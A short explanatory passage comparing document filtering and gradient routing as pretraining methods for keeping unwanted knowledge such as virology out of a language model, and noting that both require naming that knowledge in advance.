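Document filtering is the easiest of these methods to adopt because it doesn't change the model or the training procedure. Gradient routing is attractive when labels are incomplete or a developer needs several versions of the model. Both require someone to name the unwanted knowledge before pretraining, which is feasible for virology but not for knowledge that nobody expects to be a problem, such as fan fiction about fish.
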